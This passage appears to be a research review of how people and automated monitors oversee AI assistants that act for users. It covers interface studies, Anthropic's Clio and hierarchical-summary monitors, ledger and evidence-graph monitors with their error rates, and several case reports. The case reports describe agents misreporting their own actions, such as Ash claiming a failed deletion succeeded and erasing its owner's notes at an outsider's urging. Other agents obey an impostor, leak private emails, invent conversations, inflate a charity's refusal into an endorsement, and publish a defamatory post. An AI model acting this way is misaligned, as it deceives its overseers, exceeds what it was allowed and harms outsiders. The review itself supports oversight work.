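HANSEL cut the average time for correctly completed tasks from 168 to 130 seconds, and participants reported less effort and more confidence. These differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The two experiments had similar results despite their different interfaces. People worked faster and felt more confident, but they were right about as often as before.

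The time saved still has some value, because an administrator who needs less time for each summary can check more of them and may catch more errors. But she may also check fewer because she feels more certain. The experiment can't show which is more likely, because a researcher watched the participants and had asked them for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged more checking than in everyday use. Even so, some participants only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and did not examine whether those actions were correct.

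HANSEL would need two changes before it could help people check conversations. First, the software would have to open the stored email thread or play the relevant ten seconds of a call, because repeating a message the way it repeats a search on a live page would send the message again. Second, the model would have to look for promises, payments and personal data as well as evidence that supports the answer. Otherwise it would miss the same things as source links in a summary, such as the disclosure in Maria's call.

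This kind of interface is already good at showing when an answer has no supporting evidence. One agent, asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from its own knowledge without consulting any pages. HANSEL would have had no pages to display for that answer, which should make a user suspicious, as should a reported phone call with no recording.

### Silent errors

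People find errors much more easily when something visibly fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct, contained a defect that produced no warning, or failed a visible check. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident.

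Some participants who missed a silent defect had run general checks that could not have revealed it. Others had seen evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish between feeling vigilant, behaving as though one is checking, and finding the fault. A company that records when an administrator opened a summary has evidence only of the checking behaviour.

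When an assistant deals with third parties, they often see signs of trouble that the person overseeing it does not. The receptionist hears the assistant accept the fee, and the courier's phone rings every minute, but the administrator sees only a task in progress or marked "completed". For her, these are silent errors unless the third party complains or the software raises an alert.

When the user is involved may matter more than how the record looks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. By their account, the choice of strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. (The comparison is very probably *Comparing human oversight strategies for computer-use agents* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also lists.) Kraishan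 and Jitkajornwanich summarize the finding in one sentence, without naming the strategies or giving the size of the effect. If it holds for correspondence, an administrator would do better to limit what an assistant can send than to rely on repairing the damage afterward.

Involving users earlier does not guarantee that they will stop overreach either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had mostly set them to "ask", which returned the decision to them during the day. Humans explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

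### What users want from a log

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions and oversight, 57.9 percent wanted persistent information or audit logs, 56.1 percent wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and 45.8 percent wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. One interviewee asked for everything "to always be logged somewhere".

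Their reading habits are less thorough. In the same survey, 42.1 percent sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Another 2026 interview study, Dhanorkar and Passi's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers not only review the agent's work afterwards but also set limits in advance, plan with the agent and watch it live. Survey respondents also combined methods. More than half checked the result at the end, 69.2 percent interrupted or redirected the agent when necessary, and 40.2 percent sometimes let it run with little monitoring.

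People can reasonably want a log and not read it, just as they keep receipts for years without looking at them because they might need one in a dispute. The survey is therefore better evidence that people want accountability than that they intend to monitor their assistants.

People's opinions are also a poor basis for choosing a record format, because they don't show which format would help people notice problems. In the survey, 73 percent believed that they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6 percent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 respondents gave both answers. In the HANSEL study, participants' ratings of how well the interface helped them identify potential problems rose from 2.57 to 4.00 out of 5, although they corrected only two more wrong answers out of 28. In the second Magentic-UI study, participants liked the full trace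 least but ranked it highest for checking an answer.

The survey's respondents came from professional contacts and online communities and were mainly thinking of code, files and commands. Of these respondents, 58.9 percent would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, so many would refuse to use an assistant that answers customers or arranges meetings. They may want to see different things in a log than a shop owner who is checking last night's messages.

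### Choosing not to look

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions with memory, scheduled activity and connected tools. Nine regarded the companion as a romantic partner. One participant went to considerable trouble to connect an email tool so that her companion could write to pen pals without her help. She wanted it to have some privacy, including letters she would not have to see. The companion used the tool only a few times, and the interview did not establish whether she later read the messages.

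Her reason for not looking was respect, which a clearer summary would not change. Other participants held their companions to account in more familiar ways, often by setting limits after something had gone wrong. One required confirmation before the companion spent money and could review its routine activity afterwards. Another rarely interfered with what her companion wrote, but demanded that it delete and revise a forum post that revealed her occupation. A third gave her companion read-only access to files after it altered some of them and broke its own messaging connection.

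Participants could also review only what their software showed them. Feng and colleagues separately examined the code of twelve open-source projects. One of them, a companion app called Miru, adds the user's reactions to earlier messages to a record of the relationship. The researchers found no code that shows this record to the user, so if the app misreads a refusal, the user can't correct it.

Feng and colleagues propose "protective visibility" as a compromise. Users need not read a companion's diary, but they should always be able to inspect and correct what it records about them. They should also be able to inspect its actions that have consequences beyond the relationship, including purchases, public posts and messages to third parties. The letters to the pen pals would then be available if one of them complained, though nobody would have to read them before that.

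### The missing readers

The participants in all these studies use agents or play the part of someone who does. The experiments test whether they can find a wrong price, a defective program or the wrong city, but none tests whether they would notice that an assistant had pressured a reluctant customer, ignored a request to stop calling or revealed a colleague's illness. A person who is good at checking prices may be bad at noticing such behavior, particularly if the assistant's rudeness got her a better deal.

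None of these researchers interviewed the third parties either. Feng and colleagues spoke to the woman who built the email tool but not the pen pals, who could have said whether they knew they were writing to an AI and whether they minded that its owner preferred not to read their letters.

The closest substitute is the earlier study of call-centre employees, who noticed errors in AI transcripts of calls they had taken. A receptionist who took a call has the same advantage over an administrator who reads about it later. If someone sent her the summary, she could point out within seconds that it had left out the fee.

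## Tests of automated monitors that condense activity

In one of the Magentic-UI experiments, participants had about five minutes to check each answer. At that pace, a shop owner whose assistant holds 200 conversations a week would need almost 17 hours to check them all. Providers have far more to watch. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) notes that people send AI models millions of messages a day, more than any human team could analyse. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A monitor can read the records first and flag or condense them.

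### What a monitor could save

Suppose that 4 of the shop's 200 conversations contain a fault, such as a refund nobody authorised. If the owner reads 10 conversations at random, her chance of seeing at least one of the four is

1 − (190 × 189 × 188 × 187) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.19

The fraction is the chance that all four are among the 190 conversations she doesn't read.

Suppose a monitor flags 80 percent of the faulty conversations and 5 percent of the others. On average it flags 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 faulty conversations and 0.05 × 196 = 9.8 sound ones, so the owner has 13 to read, about 3 of them faulty. If she chose conversations at random instead, she would have to read 160 of the 200 to have the same 80 percent chance of seeing each faulty one.

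Even this monitor, whose two error rates are invented, would frustrate her because three out of four of its flags are false. It would also catch all four faults in only 41 percent of such weeks (0.8⁴, if it catches or misses each one independently).

### Clio and patterns across many users

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. A model first notes attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private information. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model gives each group a title and a short description. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. It discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

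Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

For safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the last privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one run, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated network, which Anthropic removed. Faff's calls to the courier also formed a pattern that no single call revealed.

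Clio is much less useful for finding a fault that happens once. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't pick out a single example of extreme misuse, and that it analyses what people write in conversations, not what happens afterwards. In Maria's call to the clinic, the assistant mentioned her psychiatrist once, to one receptionist. A system that looks for large groups of similar conversations would group that call with others about appointments. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as leads to investigate, and Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone solely because of the group their conversations fall into.

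### Summaries of summaries

A second Anthropic system looks more closely at individual accounts. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published in February 2025, describe how the company watches for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a scheme to inflate advertising clicks, and often only the pattern of requests shows which. The method has four steps:

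1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), into a few hundred. The summary covers the user's intent, any real-world outcome and details such as the language used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a usage summary, which breaks down the types of activity, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
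3. The model also assigns a level of harm, following written guidance with examples. Its instructions are to flag plainly harmful use even if the guidance doesn't describe it.
4. Staff read the usage summaries that the model has ranked as concerning. If they agree, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other requests before they decide on a warning or a ban.

The open-ended instruction in the third step helped the monitor flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the guidance did not explicitly cover.

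To test the first step, members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries with the original interactions, some from real users and some from internal tests of misuse. Allowing for minor faults, they judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. These are good scores, but at 98 percent, four summaries in every 200 would have a serious gap. The raters were also looking for harm done by the user, so a summary of Maria's call could be adequate for their purpose without mentioning the fee.

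The usage summaries are harder to grade because they contain broader inferences. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice, but staff opened the underlying interactions only when a summary led them to think something might be wrong. This procedure can expose false alarms, but it would miss harmful activity that a summary made look innocent, because nobody would open the interactions behind it. The team also compared the model's harm levels with human verdicts, but did not publish how often the model missed something.

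### Later versions

Other researchers have since borrowed the method. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to study how agents' behaviour changes during training. A model shortens each record from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condenses 36 of these summaries into another 10,000, an average of about 280 tokens, or roughly 200 words, per original record. The final summary can suggest a trend for researchers to test, but it is unlikely to include a single odd sentence from one record. *Transect* (2026), a tool for examining long agent evaluations, leaves judgements of performance to a human reviewer and advises keeping the source transcripts so that the analysis can be regenerated.

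Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, describes automated systems that search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse. The systems need stored data because the most sophisticated abuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Customers can keep that data in their own cloud storage, and their own staff review the flags to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. The announcement doesn't specify whether the systems summarise summaries, and it gives no error rates. The flags concern misuse such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials, so a company that wants to hear about unauthorised refunds will need another monitor.

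### Checking old records against new rules

A monitor that looks for one kind of fault has to reread every record when the administrator wants to check for another. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to avoid this. One model reads each record once and writes a "ledger", a factual account of the agent's actions and their results. Its instructions tell it not to judge anything and don't include the rules that will matter later. When somebody writes a rule, a second model checks the ledger against it without seeing the original record.

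The test used 900 records, including many from simulated customer service for airlines, shops and a telecom company. Its measure, AUC, is the chance that the reader rates a record that breaks a rule as more suspicious than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On four of the eight sets of rules, the reader did significantly better with ledgers written as prose than the same model did with the full records. The other four sets showed no significant difference.

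In one group of tests, the ledger helped most with a rule against emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. The score was 0.84 with the ledger and 0.59 with the full record. Even a larger model scored only 0.63 with the full record. The larger model did better on customer-service rules that required counting orders or adding up payments.

Checking one long record against eight rules took 240,000 tokens without a ledger and 45,000 to 50,000 with one, including the tokens used to write the ledger. For a single rule, using the ledger took slightly more tokens than reading the record.

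Nagarajan and colleagues found that ledgers failed on rules about the content of messages, on long outputs from computer use, and where they did not record who had taken each action. These weaknesses matter for assistants that talk to people. A ledger of Maria's call would probably show whether the assistant accepted a charge. It would be less reliable for showing whether the assistant mentioned anyone's health, since that depends on what the assistant said while explaining something else.

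### Monitors that cite their evidence

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, want a monitor to pick out the decisions that a user should verify and show her where to look. These need not be mistakes. An agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis may have a good reason, but the user might have chosen differently. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), prepares the record before the monitor reads it:

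1. Software cuts the record into pieces, each a paragraph of the agent's text or an action with its result, and numbers them.
2. It puts together the pieces that belong to the same activity: what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported.
3. It groups these activities by task, and links tasks that refer to each other.
4. A language model reads the rearranged record. It describes the decision that most needs confirmation, its effect and the choice the user should make, and cites one or two numbered pieces as evidence.

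Fixed rules carry out the first three steps, so no model can invent anything there. For Maria's call, the second step would put "move my appointment to Friday", the acceptance of a $60 fee and "I moved your appointment" side by side, making the gap easier to see than in a long log.

The method also works on program code, and two of the three benchmarks use it that way.

| Benchmark | What the researchers prepared | What the monitor has to find |
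|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 100 software projects, with 484 requirements deleted from their descriptions | Important behaviour that the description no longer mentions |
| SilentSwap | 100 projects, each with five changes that the existing tests do not detect | What changed, and where |
| FeedbackTrace | 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something | The decision that the user was about to object to |

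Sun and colleagues gave these tasks to eight models, with and without EBG. On FeedbackTrace, the models' descriptions of the decision scored 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1 without EBG and 0.28 to 0.52 with it. EBG helped more with finding evidence. With it, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in a larger share of sessions, and the range across models rose from 34–55 percent to 37–61 percent. On SilentSwap, scores for locating the changed code ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 without EBG and from 0.23 to 0.61 with it.

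Without EBG, three of the models cited a correct piece in an average of 67 percent of the shortest FeedbackTrace sessions but only 42 percent of the longest.

Better retrieval won't prevent most of these failures. Sun and colleagues examined three models' failures on FeedbackTrace and found that the model had the necessary evidence every time but still chose or described the wrong decision. Most failures on the other two benchmarks were of this kind too.

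They also ran five research tasks with a coding agent, once with an EBG-based review and once without. In one, the agent had to check a live connection to an outside service. The check passed because the software reused a stored response, and without the review the agent reported success. With the review, it reported that nobody had yet tested the live connection. The five pairs of runs illustrate how such a review works but can't show how often it would help.

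FeedbackTrace is also incomplete, because its answers come from users' objections. It can't include a decision that no user noticed, and it doesn't include objections from anyone outside the session, such as a customer.

### How many flags are false

In the main FeedbackTrace test, the monitor knew that every session contained a decision worth raising, which a real administrator wouldn't know. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which half of the cases contained nothing the user needed to hear about. The next table applies some of the results with EBG to the shop's 200 conversations, 4 of them faulty. This requires the very generous assumption that rates from coding would carry over to customer chats.

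| Monitor and test | Faults caught | False alarms | Conversations to read | Faulty ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 5% | 13 | 3.2 |
| GLM-5.3, SilentSwap | 76% | 12% | 27 | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.3, FeedbackTrace | 54% | 16% | 34 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K3, FeedbackTrace | 58% | 30% | 61 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, FeedbackTrace | 94% | 84% | 168 | 3.8 |

Luna has the best detection rate but is nearly useless here, because the owner would have to read 168 conversations, and 168 chosen at random would contain 3.4 of the faults anyway. GLM-5.3 is more helpful because its 34 conversations would contain about three times as many faults as 34 chosen at random.

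The rarer faults are, the smaller the share of flags that are correct. In the FeedbackTrace test, where half the cases warranted a flag, 77 percent of GLM-5.3's flags were correct. In the shop, where faults are much rarer, about 6 percent would be correct at the same error rates. An owner who bought the monitor because of the first figure might soon stop opening its alerts.

### Checking disclosures against a policy

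Some faults are specific enough for software to check as they happen. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, present a tool that compares what an agent does with personal data against the privacy policy that is supposed to govern it. Several language models read the policy and vote on its meaning. The result is a list with five entries for each type of data:

(data type and conditions of collection, permitted purposes, permitted recipients, retention period)

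Strictly, the type and the conditions are separate entries. In their reading of OpenAI's policy, for example, the company collects users' location when they use its services, processes it to give more accurate answers, and may disclose it to hosting providers and customer-support vendors.

While the agent works, a program on the user's device looks for sensitive data in what the agent receives and sends. AudAgent then checks whether the policy permits each use, and shows the data flows and any violations in a browser window. Zheng and colleagues argue that reading a log afterwards is not enough, because the user needs to be able to intervene.

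Such a check is only as strict as its policy. Zheng and colleagues found that many policies lack explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US Social Security numbers, and that many agents, including some built on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process these numbers through outside tools. AudAgent therefore blocks these operations even if the policy permits them. Users can also add their own rules, such as forbidden keywords.

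A rule against the word "psychiatrist" might have protected Maria if the software had checked the assistant's sentence before the receptionist heard it. But she would have had to think of the word in advance, and the rule would have missed "she has a first appointment with a therapist." A Social Security number is easier to catch because it has a fixed format. AudAgent also assumes that the software controlling the agent runs on the user's device, whereas dots and Duet run on cloud computers, so their providers would have to build in something similar.

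### One fallible summary on top of another

An obvious objection to all these systems is that they add a second unreliable account to the first, and each stage loses information. If the first stage preserves 98 percent of faults and the second catches 80 percent of those it receives, the administrator learns of about 78 percent of them.

The experiment with ledgers weakens this objection. The same model often made more accurate judgments from the ledgers than from the full records, even though the ledgers contained no extra information. Shortening a record removes distractions as well as evidence, so a reader with limited attention may gain more than it loses. This benefit depends on keeping the relevant evidence, and the ledgers often left out relevant message content.

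A separate monitor also has no earlier decision of its own to explain. But Shi and DiFranzo warned that it may rely on the same incomplete record.

Links to the log would let Maria confirm a flag such as "fee accepted without approval" in seconds, but they would not help her find faults in conversations that the monitor does not flag. In the invented example, the 187 unflagged conversations contain a total of 0.8 faults on average, so if she reads ten of them at random, she has about a 4 percent chance of finding a fault.

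This is a hopeless way to catch faults, but it is a slow and informative check on the monitor. Over a year of such weeks she would expect to find about two faults, so finding ten would mean that the monitor misses far more than she thought. A quicker check is to stage conversations with known faults, much as Anthropic's raters included internal tests of misuse. Twenty staged conversations would usually be enough to tell a monitor that catches 80 percent of such faults from one that catches 40 percent.

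## Case reports of assistants dealing with outsiders

Most of the tests so far used coding sessions, web errands or simulated customers. Case reports of assistants that contacted real people are less orderly, but they can show who looked at a record, when, and why. In several of the cases below, someone the assistant had dealt with was the first to notice a problem, and people opened the records only afterwards.

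### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* describes a laboratory study in which twenty AI researchers talked to six AI agents by email and on Discord over two weeks in February 2026. The researchers were encouraged to try to break the agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging services, files and scheduled tasks. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each agent had an owner who could change its permissions, and the paper calls everyone else a non-owner.

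The set-up was very permissive. The agents could run any command on their own virtual machines and rewrite their own instructions. The laboratory did not follow OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels. The paper aims to show that certain failures can happen and gives no failure rates.

The owners had better records than most administrators will have. Discord kept the chats, the email provider kept the messages, and OpenClaw kept transcripts of the agents' sessions. Each agent also wrote daily notes and a long-term memory file, both of which it could edit. By default, OpenClaw prompted the agent every half hour to go through a checklist and raise anything that needed attention. If the agent answered that nothing did, the software suppressed the answer. An owner who heard nothing couldn't tell whether nothing important had happened or the agent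 had misjudged what was important.

### A deleted message that was still there

Natalie Shapira, the paper's first author, sent an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash then announced on a public Discord channel that it would reply silently by email, which revealed that there was a secret. Shapira asked Ash to delete her message. It had no tool for deleting email, so after some discussion and with her approval, it wiped the email program on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone.

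Ash's owner, Chris, had not approved anything. He checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there, but Ash could no longer use its email. He had to reinstall the mail server by hand.

Chris could have learned from the chat log who asked for the deletion and who approved it, and he could have seen the reset in the session transcript. Only the mailbox showed that the message had survived, on a server that the reset did not touch. A program that compared Ash's report with its log might even have accepted the report, since the log contained a reset that appeared to have worked.

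The next day Chris asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that "Nuclear options work" and that the episode confirmed it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". In the post, Ash revealed to strangers that the secret existed and presented the deletion as a success, although it had failed and had left Chris without his agent's email. A day later the researchers heard that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password, apparently because of the post.

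Another of Ash's summaries, about its first week of emailing people, named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained on Discord. Ash offered to remove his name, and as he kept pressing, it deleted the researchers' names, addresses and research descriptions from its memory file and daily notes. It assured him that the record was gone, but the names were still in the current session's working context. A second researcher caught Ash acknowledging in another conversation that it knew Alex.

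Alex had a fair complaint, but the notes belonged to Chris too. Chris intervened only after Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave the server. By then Alex, an outsider, had persuaded Ash to erase part of Chris's record. The researchers could still see what Ash had removed because they had a history of every edit to the files. Without such a history, notes that an assistant can rewrite are poor evidence in a dispute.

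### Help for the wrong person

The agents did most of what non-owners asked if it didn't look harmful. One agent, Ash, gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine of them. Another agent, Jarvis, managed email for a fictional owner. It refused a direct request for his Social Security number but later handed over complete emails that contained the number, his bank account and medical details.

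A self-report could have described either episode, accurately but incompletely, as helping a colleague find some messages. To see the problem, the owner would need to know who had asked and what the agent had sent. A good activity record includes both.

Asking the agent about the leak afterwards might not have helped an owner much, because the agent's first answer could have been incomplete. Jarvis first listed six email conversations for the researcher, and found eighteen when he told it to check again.

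Ash also did not remember its earlier exchange with the researcher when he moved their conversation to a private channel. He pasted in a transcript, and Ash accepted it and apologised for its own mistakes. The transcript was genuine, but Ash relied on the outsider's copy even though Discord also had one.

The division into sessions also mattered in a test where a researcher pretended to be Chris. Ash recognised the impostor in one channel, but in a new private channel, where it had no access to its earlier suspicions, it accepted him as its owner and deleted its memory files, including its notes on the people it had dealt with. The researchers reconstructed the episode from Discord's messages and OpenClaw's transcripts. If Ash's notes had been the only record, the impostor would have destroyed the evidence of his actions.

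Some effects on the owner did not appear in any conversation. When a non-owner asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two programs that would run forever and reported "Setup Complete". Two other agents, Doug and Mira, kept files on a researcher who had asked them to remember her, and the files kept growing. She then sent a series of large attachments, and after the tenth the email server stopped working. Their owner, Andy, could follow the growth because he was watching the server's storage for the experiment. According to the paper, the agent gave the owner no warning.

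### A summary that worked

The study's best example of a summary working as intended also involves Doug and Mira. Shapira had asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When Andy reminded them to deal with their email, both posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. Doug replied to Mira's summary by warning that Shapira was probing both of them in the same way. Mira asked Andy which of them had judged the request correctly, and then announced that it would refuse such requests from Shapira in future.

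Anyone who read the channel could see that an outsider had made the same odd request twice, which neither summary alone would have shown. It is doubtful that the new policy would have lasted, because the researchers found no trace of it in Mira's memory files. Andy would have had to rely on the agent's promise in the chat.

A human watching live can also misread what is happening. At one point two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages, and the senders' names were visible in the channel.

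In a test after the two weeks were over, Shapira posed as Chris and told Ash to spread a fabricated accusation. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several of them asked her about the message, probably much sooner than anyone would have found it in a log. These contacts were colleagues who knew whom to ask, but a stranger who received the email would have had only Ash's address.

### Conversations that never took place

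The laboratory agents mostly misreported their own actions, but in spring 2025 a shopkeeping assistant invented the other side of a conversation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The assistant, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler, and the assistant's email tool could not send real emails.

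On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

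Anthropic's employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send many emails to the company's security staff. Its internal notes soon described a meeting that never took place, in which the security staff told Claudius that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

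Claudius kept notes because the full history of the shop was too long for the model to process at once. An administrator who read only those notes on 2 April would have found a tidy explanation for a day of strange behavior. Claudius's claim about the blazer was easy to disbelieve, but a chat with a supplier's employee called Sarah would look normal in a shopkeeper's records. Only someone from Andon Labs would know that she didn't exist. A rule that every reported conversation must link to a stored message would have exposed both the false explanation and the invented chat without help from the other party.

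Such a rule would not have caught a more ordinary error. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Claudius actually sent those messages, so a summary could have described them accurately. Someone would have found the mistake only by comparing the account in the messages with the shop's real one.

An assistant can also distort a real reply. In the AI Village, a public project of the non-profit Sage, AI models with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, by Shoshannah Tekofsky, reviews about 300 emails that Claude models there tried to send over two weeks, first to charities and later to games journalists. The models had built a tool that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and they asked the charities to use it. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied. Two of its representatives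 wrote separately to decline.

One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which gave them "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the models' claims became steadily more flattering. They said that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that a senior director had tested it, and eventually Claude Opus 4.1 described it as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Opus had received one of the refusals itself, and its memory contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof.

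This is the closest documented parallel to an assistant that reports a clinic's "no" as a "yes". Heifer could not easily correct the story because the models sent it to other organisations. Tekofsky could trace the change because the project kept the replies, the outgoing emails, the models' stated reasoning and their memory. She found no stated intention to lie. The models had also invented most of the email addresses, which limited the damage because only a few dozen emails reached a person.

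Outsiders can also check what assistants in the AI Village report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up pages for its online shop, and a fan of the project wrote to tell it that none of this had happened.

### Six minutes on Christmas Day

On 25 December 2025 the AI Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 sent an effusive email of thanks to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded furiously on Bluesky. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the project's public records to find out how the email had come about.

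The project has a page for replaying the models' work, but Willison could not easily find the incident there. He noticed that the page loaded what looked like full transcripts in the background, so he saved everything it loaded and had an AI coding agent search the files for Pike's name and put the relevant entries in order.

| Time (UTC) | What the model reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | It had found Pike's address in the public record of a code change and typed it into an email |
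| 18:39:29 | It had typed the subject, but not the text |
| 18:42:26 | It had typed the text, but had not yet checked it or clicked "Send" |
| 18:43:34 | It had sent the email, and the "Sent" folder had grown from 58 messages to 59 |

By the standards of the coding studies, these are excellent self-reports. The model separates what it had typed from what it had verified, and claims success only after a check. The only slip that stands out is a reference to day 268 of the project, although Willison found the episode on the replay page for day 265. But in the entries Willison published, the model checks only whether the email had gone out, not whether Pike would want it, and no human approves it. An accurate record can therefore describe a bad decision in detail without showing the reader that it was bad.

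The last entry also listed two earlier recipients, the programming language designers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. Someone investigating Pike's complaint would have found two more people who might also have complaints.

The email to Pike included a notice that it came from an AI whose conversations were public, and a link to the AI Village. But it gave the model's name as the sender, which led some readers to blame the wrong organisation. Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with running the project.

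After Willison published his article on 26 December, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, replied that the team had now instructed the models not to send unsolicited emails. He acknowledged that it should probably have done so when they began writing to charities. His team at Sage already had information about those earlier emails, since Tekofsky's review of them had appeared on 21 November. The review dealt mainly with whether the emails were true, while Willison objected to the models writing to strangers at all without a human reviewing the messages.

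The project's own summary is less informative than the log. According to It's FOSS's _F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious_, the summary described the models as sending famous programmers hundreds of unsolicited emails, receiving complaints from van Rossum and Dan Abramov, another programmer, and then "building thoughtful consent-based frameworks". The quoted sentence omits the new instructions that Binksmith described, so a reader could easily conclude that the models had changed course by themselves.

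### An agent that nobody claimed

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, software that programmers use to draw charts. Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026 an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to the post in the discussion of its proposal.

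In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes what he could see from outside. The agent's proposal, the rejection and the post attacking him were all public. So were a second post, in which the agent listed what it had learned from the dispute, including "Fight back", and a later apology. These records show what the account published and what it was responding to. Shambaugh could also tell that the first post presented invented details as facts.

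He could not see which model had written it, who ran the agent, or what instructions it had. He inferred from how people commonly use OpenClaw that more than likely no human had told the agent to attack him. He asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if necessary, and asked anyone unsure whether the agent was theirs to check what their AI had been doing. An owner might plausibly not know, because people leave this software running for a week at a time.

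The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on the code-sharing site GitHub and that no one had claimed responsibility. In mid-February, a person came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, this operator called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between several AI models.

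The operator also claimed neither to have commissioned the post nor to have read it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh, The Decoder reports. This may well be true, but the public traces can't confirm it. A post that an agent wrote alone looks the same from outside as one that a human requested in a private message. The operator's instructions might support the claim, if the software kept them. But the operator controlled the machine, and could have deleted an instruction before showing anyone the rest. Even an honest operator would find it hard to prove that there had been no such message. (Tracing an agent to its owner, and deciding who is liable, raise legal questions that are separate from this one.)

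The operator's account also describes how little supervision there was. The agent published the attack on a public website under its own name, so anyone could have found it by reading the blog, without a special log. Reading the blog would not have prevented the attack, however. For the operator to see posts before strangers did, the agent needed to ask for approval before publishing anything.

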